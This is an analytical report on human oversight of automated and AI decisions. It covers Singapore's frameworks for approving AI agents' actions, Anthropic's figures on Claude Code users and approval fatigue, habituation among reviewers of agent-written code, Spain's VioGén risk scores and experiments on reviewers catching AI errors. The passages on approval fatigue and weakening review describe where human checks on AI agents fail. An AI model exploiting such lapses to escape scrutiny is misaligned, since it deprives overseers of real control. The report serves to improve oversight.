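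Taking feasibility into account can reduce human involvement where the stakes are highest. For example, a driverless car can kill someone, but a person can't approve every turn it makes. The PDPC partly addresses this by recommending that people be able to take control of safety-critical systems, or that the systems shut down safely where human control isn't possible. It also suggests considering alternatives to AI when the cost of using AI ethically exceeds the benefit. An organisation that can't provide the human involvement a decision needs should therefore at least ask whether to automate it.

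The matrix doesn't distinguish between the people or organisations harmed. It puts harm to "an individual (or organisation)" on the same axis, although their interests can conflict. If DBS's model misses a criminal's transfer, the bank may be fined, but if it flags an innocent customer, most of the harm falls on her. A bank that fears fines more than complaints could rate the missed transfer as severe and the false alarm as minor, and its matrix would still look reasonable.

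Elsewhere the PDPC asks organisations to consider who is most vulnerable, and warns that some risks appear only at group level, as when many investors follow the same stock recommendations. But an organisation can consider all this and still fill in the matrix as if every affected person were the same. Canada's scored levels have a similar weakness, because they also apply to a whole system.

### Which of an agent's actions need approval

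One of the PDPC's examples already gives people different roles within a single system. Suade Labs, which sells software for complying with financial regulation, keeps a human in the loop for the results, because interpreting them takes expert knowledge and a mistake could be expensive. People only supervise the tuning of the model.

AI agents make this kind of division much more important. An agent handling a company's invoices might read 100 files, draft 40 letters and make one payment. A human in the loop for the whole task would have to approve every file the agent opens, but without one, nobody would approve the payment.

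On 22 January 2026 in Davos, Singapore's digital minister launched the framework for agents, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). It's voluntary too, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The current text, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), dates from May.

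IMDA keeps the two axes, now called likelihood and impact, but applies them to what an agent can reach and do. The impact is greater if the agent can see sensitive data, change records or do things that are hard to undo. Errors are more likely if it chooses its own steps, has a complicated task or takes in untrusted information from outside.

The organisation should limit the agent's access before deciding which actions need human approval. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the data and tools its task requires, and enforcing this through permissions rather than instructions to the agent. If the agent can read the customer database but not change it, nobody has to approve deletions. Baum and Laux would call setting these limits anticipatory involvement.

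For what the agent can still do, IMDA recommends human approval at certain checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

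Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. The reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan, not just accept or refuse it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason.

IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company that applied similar reasoning to its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. It therefore gave reversibility and feasibility, which the PDPC had put in a footnote, the same standing as severity.

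The agent handles about 60 percent of the requests, including password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

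This division is sensible, but reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible. It can withdraw an employee's access to a folder of salaries at any time, but the employee will still know what he read there.

### Do people still read the requests?

A checkpoint helps only if the person there examines the request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent.

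More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users may watch the agent more intelligently as they gain experience. The company therefore argues against rules requiring a human to approve every action.

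The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they first appear. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these may have prevented harm, but many were probably just meant to get the work done.

The interruption rate per turn can also be misleading if experienced users' turns contain more actions. Suppose a new user's turn has 10 actions and an experienced user's has 30. Interrupting 5 percent of the short turns means 5 interruptions per 1,000 actions, while interrupting 9 percent of the long ones means 3. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

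The other reading is that people have stopped checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of this. The company published these figures in August to explain why it was replacing manual approval of each action with an automated check as the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Users approved 97 percent of requests for permission, which proves little because most of the requests were probably safe. But they rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, users evidently do push back when they have something substantial to consider.

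The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

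This looks like approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down a person's attention. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, so the 13.6 percent may be too pessimistic. Those who had seen 50 requests may also have differed from those who had seen only a few. But even the early rate is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

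In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of approval, independently of the company. They analyzed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. When the reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth to 42.4 percent in the latest. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

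The size of the submissions hardly changed, and approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think this pattern best fits habituation under a growing workload, in which reviewers got used to the agents' code and inspected it less. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before.

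That argument assumes that comments measure reviewers' effort, but the number of comments also depends on how many faults the code has. If the code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they read it as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the code's quality and can't rule out that it improved.

Their results also suggest a problem with one of IMDA's recommendations. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, since a very fast response may indicate fatigue. But in the study, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell. Submissions were probably waiting longer in a queue. An organisation that tracks response times should therefore measure how long the reviewer has the request open.

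The evidence that people stop reading individual requests is stronger than the evidence that they monitor the agent well instead. Both could be true, of different users or of the same user on different days. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with experienced users who have automatic approval on and counting how many stop the agent when it appears to do something dangerous.

### 200 approvals or 10

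Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 4 of them harmful, and its supervisor has one hour a day for approvals. She has 18 seconds per request if the agent requests approval for every action, and six minutes if it requests approval for only 10.

Suppose she catches 15 percent of harmful actions when she spends 18 seconds on each request, which is close to what the testers managed, and 70 percent when she spends six minutes, which is a guess. If she reviews all 200 requests, she sees all 4 harmful actions and stops 0.6 of them a day on average. If she reviews only the 10 requests and they include 3 of the harmful actions, she stops 2.1 on average.

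But this depends on which 10 actions the agent asks about. If someone picked them at random, they would contain only 0.2 harmful actions a day on average, and she would stop 0.14, far fewer than with 200 requests. Let q be the share of harmful actions that reach her. Asking about 10 is better when:

q × 0.70 > 0.15

So q has to be above about 21 percent, which isn't a demanding standard for checkpoints that target payments, deletions and other risky actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, which would be one or two of the 200. The estimate relies on an AI model's classification and mostly reflects software work, but it suggests that a person could often review every irreversible action properly and still have time for others.

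The calculation counts all harmful actions equally. Stopping two wrong calendar entries doesn't make up for the harm if the one action that never reaches her empties a bank account. The organisation should choose checkpoints by the severity of a mistake as well as its probability. This applies the reasoning of the 2020 matrix to actions.

### The person who configures the agent and the people it affects

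IMDA gives end users their own responsibilities. Employees who build agents into their work should learn how agents commonly fail, and keep enough basic skill to do the job when the agent can't. Customers and other outside users of an organisation's agent should learn what it can do, what they need to check themselves and which human to contact if they're dissatisfied.

Users may also set their own approval thresholds. The technology company Tencent lets users and organisations choose how often its coding agent needs approval in each project, with looser settings for a prototype than for a system that handles sensitive data. A programmer who uses loose settings on her own prototype mostly risks her own work.

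Suppose a clinic receptionist sets up an agent to manage appointments. Approving forty cancellations a day is tedious, so she lets the agent cancel any appointment the patient hasn't confirmed. IMDA uses scheduling as an example of an action that's easy to reverse, because the agent can reschedule. That's true of the clinic's calendar, but a patient who missed the reminder because he was in hospital may have waited five months for the appointment and may have to wait months for another.

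The receptionist saves time, but the patient bears the risk and had no say in the settings. As with platform settings, her control can't justify less protection for him. IMDA's rule that users shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have doesn't protect him either, because the receptionist is allowed to cancel appointments. The patient can complain if he knows whom to contact, but by then someone else may have his slot.

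A better rule would let users add approvals for any action but remove them only for actions that mainly affect themselves. The clinic, not the receptionist, would then decide which cancellations need human approval, and it could require approval whenever the patient has waited more than a month.

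## Spain's VioGén: what happens when police may overrule a risk score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner or former partner, police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. The estimated risk level determines how much protection she gets. Officers may raise that level but not lower it, a rule much like the one suggested for the clinic.

The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. They had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments by January 2025, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which contains the system's current rules.

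### From a questionnaire to police protection

An officer, never the woman herself, fills in the form. The officer is supposed to compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents, and to have a first result before the woman leaves the station. Officers can then redo the form for up to 72 hours as they learn more.

The version of VioGén introduced in 2019 had 35 items, such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. The software gives each item a weight and adds up the weights. In an earlier version, a total above about 22 points meant medium risk and one above about 45 meant extreme risk, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Anyone with the weights could check such a sum by hand, but the system is hard for outsiders to audit without the exact formula. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm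 attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that a psychologist who has long been in charge of the system declined to disclose the formula.

At each risk level, police must take specific measures as well as those required at lower levels. The case numbers in the table are from the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

| Level | Active cases, October 2025 | Routine reassessment | Examples of protection |
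|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, visits or calls |
| Medium | 14,753 | Within 30 days | Interview in person, occasional checks at her home and workplace |
| High | 988 | Within 7 days | Frequent random checks on the man's movements |
| Extreme | 23 | Within 72 hours | Permanent protection by officers in person |

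Since 2019 the software has used a second scale to check for signs that the man might kill her. If it finds them in a case rated medium risk or above, it adds a note to the police report recommending that the court seek a further expert assessment.

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) places VioGén outside the AI Act's definition of AI because it doesn't learn from new cases or adjust its own thresholds. The EU's rights agency, which wants authorities to read that definition broadly, might disagree. If Martínez Garay is right, the Act's oversight rules will not cover a system that helps decide which women get a police guard.

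### What changed in 2025

The ministry began using a new platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and the new rules took effect on 30 June 2025. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Police must now enter more information about each woman, and agencies can share it more easily.

The ministry also abolished the lowest of the five old levels, "no apreciado", which meant that the police saw no particular risk. Cases at that level now count as low risk. The ministry acknowledges in the new rules that some women at that level later suffered serious attacks.

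Replacing VioGén's two lowest risk levels with a single low level makes the label more accurate, but it hasn't moved many women into the levels with more protection. The two lowest levels together held 87 percent of active cases in 2021, and the single low level held 85 percent in October 2025.

Under the new rules, "low" means roughly the risk faced by an average woman in a population of victims, with some additional risk factors taken into account. A judge or lawyer who sees only the word could easily conclude, wrongly, that the woman is about as safe as anyone else.

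Eticas described the one-way rule in 2022, before the new version was introduced. Under the current rules, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software. However, they can raise a score based on evidence that the form doesn't cover, but can't lower one they think is too high.

### How often officers keep the score

Officers keep the software's score about 95 percent of the time. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch take this figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have stayed stable for ten years, or people may be repeating the old figure. Neither source gives a rate for the new version.

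Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. It also cites a 2020 study that found officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload. This is more worrying than the 95 percent figure, because there is no obvious reason for the software to become more accurate when the police are busier.

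But the figure leaves out much of what officers do. They decide whom to interview, how to interpret a frightened woman's answer and whether to mark an item as "yes", "no" or "not known". These choices affect the score before anyone can override it. An officer who thinks the score is too high could also change an answer afterwards, which would lower it without appearing as an override.

Bad information can do more damage than a bad formula. A woman from southern Spain whom The New York Times calls Luz repeatedly received a low score because she was afraid and ashamed to tell everything to the police, some of whom she knew. After she worked with a specialised lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

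Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80 percent reported problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it while in shock. About 35 percent didn't know their risk level because nobody had told them. The sample is small and came through a survivors' network, so these percentages may not hold for all women in VioGén. The current rules require police to tell each woman her level and the main indicators behind it, which gives her a chance to notice a mistake.

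VioGén's override rate isn't easy to compare with those of other systems. In Poland's employment offices, a low rate might reflect obedience, since some managers forbade overrides. VioGén's rules forbid any change to the score in one direction. Two systems could have the same override rate even if officials in one agreed with the software and officials in the other had no choice.

### Killings after a low score

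In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She got a restraining order a few days later, but her family and friends say her husband largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police wouldn't act because of the low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating.

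In judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, The New York Times found risk levels for 98 women whose current or former partners later killed them. Fifty-five of the women had been at one of the two lowest levels. In one 2016 case, a judge refused a restraining order and cited the risk score as a reason. The woman's family later won a court case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

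The scores can still be useful despite the 55 cases, because most cases in VioGén are at the low levels. Martínez, García and colleagues, in *Policía predictiva*, put the share at between 87 and 94 percent from 2015 to 2021. If we take 90 percent as typical, those cases led to 56 percent of the killings, and the other 10 percent led to 44 percent. A case at medium risk or above was then about seven times as likely to end in a killing as one at a low level. This is a rough estimate, because a woman's level changes over time and the figures cover different years. The true difference in danger may be even larger, since women at the higher levels also got more protection.

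Another count is less reassuring. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had been rated at the two lowest risk levels. That 93 percent is about what one would expect if the scores had no connection with the killings, although the ministry has since revised the questionnaire. More recently, Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the new version because three of the last four victims in the region had a low rating. But about 89 percent of the region's active cases have that rating, and four deaths are too few to show much.

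The ministry objects to judging VioGén by the scores of homicide victims. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. It also says that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed.

The ministry's own homicide scale supports its point about rarity. According to Eticas, the developers reported that the scale flagged 84 percent of the cases that ended in homicide and correctly left 60 percent of the others unflagged. At the ministry's rate, 30 of every 100,000 women assessed would be killed. The scale would flag about 25 of them, along with about 40,000 other women, which is far too many for the police to guard.

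The ministry also defends VioGén by saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007, and it calls the system's contribution an "incontestable fact". The fall is encouraging, but VioGén's part in it is open to dispute, because courts, police training and women's willingness to report may also have changed over those years. Nobody could ethically leave a comparison group without an assessment, so it's very hard to separate the software's effect from other changes.

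Official studies provide some evidence that the questionnaire predicts new violence. Researchers developing an earlier version followed 3,907 women for several months, using 60 percent of the cases to build the model and the rest to test it. Eticas complains that most such studies come from people who helped develop VioGén. The studies also test the questionnaire itself, so we can't tell from them whether officers improve on its result.

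The Eticas audit doesn't show this either. The ministry never gave Eticas its data, so Eticas used public records on 126 women whose partners killed them after they had gone to the police. It counted 71 of these cases as VioGén's errors because the women had no protection order. But judges grant those orders, and the records contained no risk scores. For the same reason, the audit doesn't support its claim that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Of the women without children, 6 of 21 had an order, compared with 48 of 100 with children. This difference could be due to how judges decide, or to chance.

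### Two police forces with the same override rate

Even an accurate and recent override rate wouldn't settle whether the officers are doing their job. Suppose that a score is wrong if a specialist with plenty of time and all the evidence would have chosen another level. With p, s and f as in the tax example, officers change this share of the scores:

p·s + (1 − p)·f

Two hypothetical police forces each assess 10,000 women. In the northern force, 5 percent of the scores are wrong. Officers catch 60 percent of these errors but also change 2 percent of the correct scores. In the southern force, 20 percent of the scores are wrong. Officers catch 15 percent of these errors and change 2.4 percent of the correct scores.

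| | Northern force | Southern force |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 500 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 300 | 300 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 1,700 |
| Right scores wrongly changed | 190 | 192 |
| Share of all scores changed | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Both forces keep about 95 percent of the scores. But after officers review them, 390 women in the north have the wrong risk level, compared with 1,892 in the south.

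Checking the overrides wouldn't reveal the difference either, because about 61 percent of them were correct in both forces. The forces differ in the scores that officers left alone, of which about 2 percent were wrong in the north and 18 percent in the south.

An inspector could therefore draw a random sample of 300 unchanged scores from each force and have specialists reassess those women without seeing the original scores. They should find about 6 errors in the north and 54 in the south. In some cases, the specialists would need to conduct new interviews, because the files don't include information the police never asked for. In Hemid's case, neighbours told The New York Times that the police had never interviewed them.

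Spain's Ministry of the Interior already convenes a committee to examine the circumstances of each killing, according to the ministry's *News*. These reviews may reveal warning signs that officers overlooked. But they cover only killings, so they can't show how many other women have the wrong risk level, or whether officers saw the same signs in cases where nobody died.

Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. Police could do this by recording a risk level before the software displays one. If officers initially disagreed with the software in 25 percent of cases but changed the score in only 5 percent, they would be giving way to it in most of those disagreements. The specialists' reassessments could show whether they were usually right to do so. The police should also log any answers that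 officers change after seeing a score, since officers may be using these changes to override the score without recording an override.

Figures on later attacks would also help, if interpreted carefully. If a woman at the extreme risk level isn't attacked, the police guarding her may be the reason, but someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that her score had been too high.

### Raising protection but never lowering it

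The one-way rule guards against officers wrongly taking protection away, and there are good reasons to fear that they would. One woman told Eticas that police refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country, and another said that an officer called her a liar. If officers like these could lower scores, they could do so out of prejudice. Understaffed units would also be constantly tempted to lower scores.

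Underestimating the risk is also worse than overestimating it, because a woman who doesn't get the police visits she needs may die, while unnecessary visits waste police time. If only one kind of override is possible, police should be allowed to raise the score.

However, the rule limits what oversight can achieve, because officers cannot lower a score. If half of the wrong scores are too high, even perfect officers can correct only half of the errors. The northern force's detection rate of 60 percent would then be impossible under Spain's rule.

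Officers may only raise a risk score, and doing so creates more work. An officer who raises a woman's score to medium risk commits colleagues to interviews and checks, and may have to explain why. Leaving the score alone avoids this, and the officer can cite the software's assessment if something goes wrong. Police unions say that many units are already overwhelmed, with some officers responsible for more than 100 victims each. The rule may therefore add less protection than one would expect.

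When protection is scarce, scoring some women too high leaves less for others. A hypothetical police unit has 60 hours a week to protect 100 women. It uses all 60 by spending 15 hours on the one woman at high risk, two hours on each of 14 at medium risk, and 12 minutes on each of 85 at low risk. Officers then raise five women from low to medium, so the unit needs 69 hours. If it takes the whole nine-hour shortfall from the medium group, each of the 19 women now in that group gets about 92 minutes instead of 120.

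Suppose four of the 19 belong at low risk and the officers know it. If the officers could move those four down, the other 15 would get about 113 minutes each. The rule protects the four from a mistaken reduction, but it takes 21 minutes a week from each of the other 15, who need the time more.

Under the current rules, an officer who lacks the resources to provide the compulsory measures must tell whoever can assign more staff and record the problem in VioGén. This is better than quietly lowering the women's scores to fit the budget, because it keeps the shortage visible, but it helps the women only if the extra staff arrive.

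Limited resources have also affected the scores themselves. When the developers set the thresholds for an earlier version, one criterion was that the number of cases at each level should fit the resources available. The share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from about 6 percent in 2015 to 13 percent in 2021, so Eticas goes too far in concluding that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as resources allow. But an officer who defers to the score is still deferring partly to that earlier decision about resources, as well as to a judgement about danger.

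A score that is too high also affects the accused man, since police may monitor his movements before any court has convicted him. This intrusion seems acceptable when the woman is in serious danger. But whether it is more cautious to raise or lower a score depends on whose rights are at stake. Catalonia's prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. If prison staff could only raise such a score, a prisoner whose risk the software had overestimated could lose a chance of release, and nobody could correct the mistake.

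The ministry could keep VioGén's present rule, that police may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, for the officer who takes the first report. That officer may be inexperienced and has only just met her. At a later reassessment, two specialised officers could be allowed to lower her level if they had interviewed her and each gave written reasons. Inspectors could check a sample of the reductions. This would free some time for women in greater danger, but it would require enough specialists. By Eticas' count, only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitored VioGén cases had specialised in gender violence. The present rule is probably safer for police forces without those specialists.

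## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

Spanish police keep about 95 percent of VioGén's scores, but nobody knows how many of those scores are wrong. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know which outputs are wrong, or build in a flaw themselves, and can see how reviewers respond.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether a human decision-maker protects applicants from a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy as "applicants". The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan, tripled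 it and chose how much to repay.

The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would work or repay well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score.

The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice. They earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. The researchers told those who got advice from the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

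Despite this warning, they followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Without advice, deciders had somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model didn't reduce bias by nationality.

Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the deciders chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But people can ignore most of the advice and still absorb its bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers see 100 pairs, each with an equally good man and woman. On their own, they would choose the man in 48 pairs, while the software recommends the man in 80. If they follow the software in 20 pairs picked at random and decide the rest themselves, they choose about 54 men. In this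 example, overrides protect women only if reviewers direct them at the biased recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that deciders overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But those preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups, so the fair model seems to have neither reduced nor increased people's prejudices.

Nobody paid the deciders to be fair, and most would have earned more by following either model every time. The experiment is therefore a good test of how recruiters act when their employer rewards performance, but a poor test of reviewers whose job is to look for discrimination.

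Interviews with 13 of the participants are consistent with these results. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted guidance on when to override the software and feedback on how decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

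Reviewers may also behave differently when discrimination is on their minds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, looked for "selective adherence", where people follow an algorithm more readily when it confirms their stereotypes. They didn't find it among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal.

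### A transparent model and a flat with three bathrooms

Wimmer and Doneda would accept milder human intervention when a system is transparent. One reason to agree would be that reviewers can spot a transparent system's mistakes more easily. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

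Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed how many dollars it added for each bathroom and square foot, and others saw only its predictions. Some models used two facts about the flat and others used eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

People who saw the clear model with two facts were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where following it would have made them more accurate.

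The last flat was chosen to test whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who were shown the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who were not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had similar results.

The likely reason is information overload, since someone busy with the numbers in the formula may not notice that the flat is odd. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This improved their estimates and essentially eliminated the clear model's disadvantage.

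The researchers could design the trap because the model was transparent, and its formula showed them that it would overvalue bathrooms. Transparency thus helped people find weaknesses in the model, even though it hindered those reviewing single cases. It may still justify lighter review if auditors use it to find and fix such weaknesses, or if the people affected use it to contest decisions, which these experiments didn't test. It doesn't seem to justify lighter review on the grounds that caseworkers will catch more errors.

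### Explanations from language models

Those participants saw a formula, but a language model can explain its answer in fluent prose. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

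The questions had two possible answers, so we can read the detection rate and the wrongful change rate from the results.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers that people rejected (s) | Right answers that people rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people reject fewer answers, both right and wrong, so their effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 90 percent of the time, these rates imply that explanations raise people's overall accuracy from about 63 to 72 percent, even though people catch fewer errors. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether explanations help, depending on which of these they measure. For a law meant to have humans catch errors, the detection rate is more relevant.

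Sources did better, since people caught more errors and rejected fewer right answers. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people clicked, they correctly answered 37 percent of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with 24 percent when they didn't. That difference may arise because careful people click more. The links were also real and mostly accurate, but a model that cites irrelevant or invented sources might gain trust it doesn't deserve.

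People also caught more of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 30 percent compared with 17 percent when it was consistent. This result is tentative because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, reported better results for explanations. They raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent, though this gain was only just statistically significant. Explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, but breaking the advice down into finer parts did, which fits the idea that too much detail can distract people.

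### When combining people and AI helps

If Theta were right 90 percent of the time, someone who accepted every answer would score 90 percent, well above any group in the table. This comparison is harsh on people because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, but reviewers lower accuracy in many other experiments too.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

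The results varied widely between studies. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. However, the same team had found a similar pattern in an earlier review done by hand, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a loss of 0.23 overall and 0.27 for decisions, as opposed to creative tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, but the newer result doesn't suggest a lasting improvement.

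In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. In both, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
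| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the system made 27 errors per 100 pictures, and people raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, which puts their detection rate at 63 percent or higher. So people can be good reviewers when they are better at the task than the software is.

In the hotel task, they created more errors than they corrected. With p as the system's error rate, a reviewer improves accuracy only if:

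s / f > (1 − p) / p

To correct as many errors as they introduce, reviewers need a detection rate 2.7 times their wrongful change rate when 27 percent of outputs are wrong, and 49 times when 2 percent are wrong. At the 2 percent error rate, a reviewer who wrongly changes 1 percent of the right outputs must therefore catch 49 percent of the wrong ones. As software improves, fewer people will be able to reach the required detection rate.

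People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

How people work with the system may matter too. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding was exploratory. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked interactively with a language model did better than people alone. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. In a benefits office, an official usually sees a score on a screen and accepts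 or rejects it, which is closer to the advice-only setup.

### Designs meant to raise the detection rate

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The experiments so far give somewhat more support to the first group.

One such remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output. In the third flat-price experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and the clear model no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to estimate prices before or after seeing the model's output, and they also changed other parts of the task. Green cites other experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved the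 results.

In a pilot for the same experiment, people estimated a flat's price, saw the model's prediction and moved on to the next flat. But those with the simple, clear model began to make estimates closer to its predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned its formula. Baum and Laux feared the same would happen to officials who work with a system for years. An agency that relies on first judgements may therefore need some reviewers who rarely see the system's output.

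The alert about unusual flats worked in a randomised comparison, so the evidence for it is stronger. But the researchers wrote the alert knowing where the model would fail. An agency would need software or an auditor to recognise unusual cases, and could still miss those nobody had thought of.

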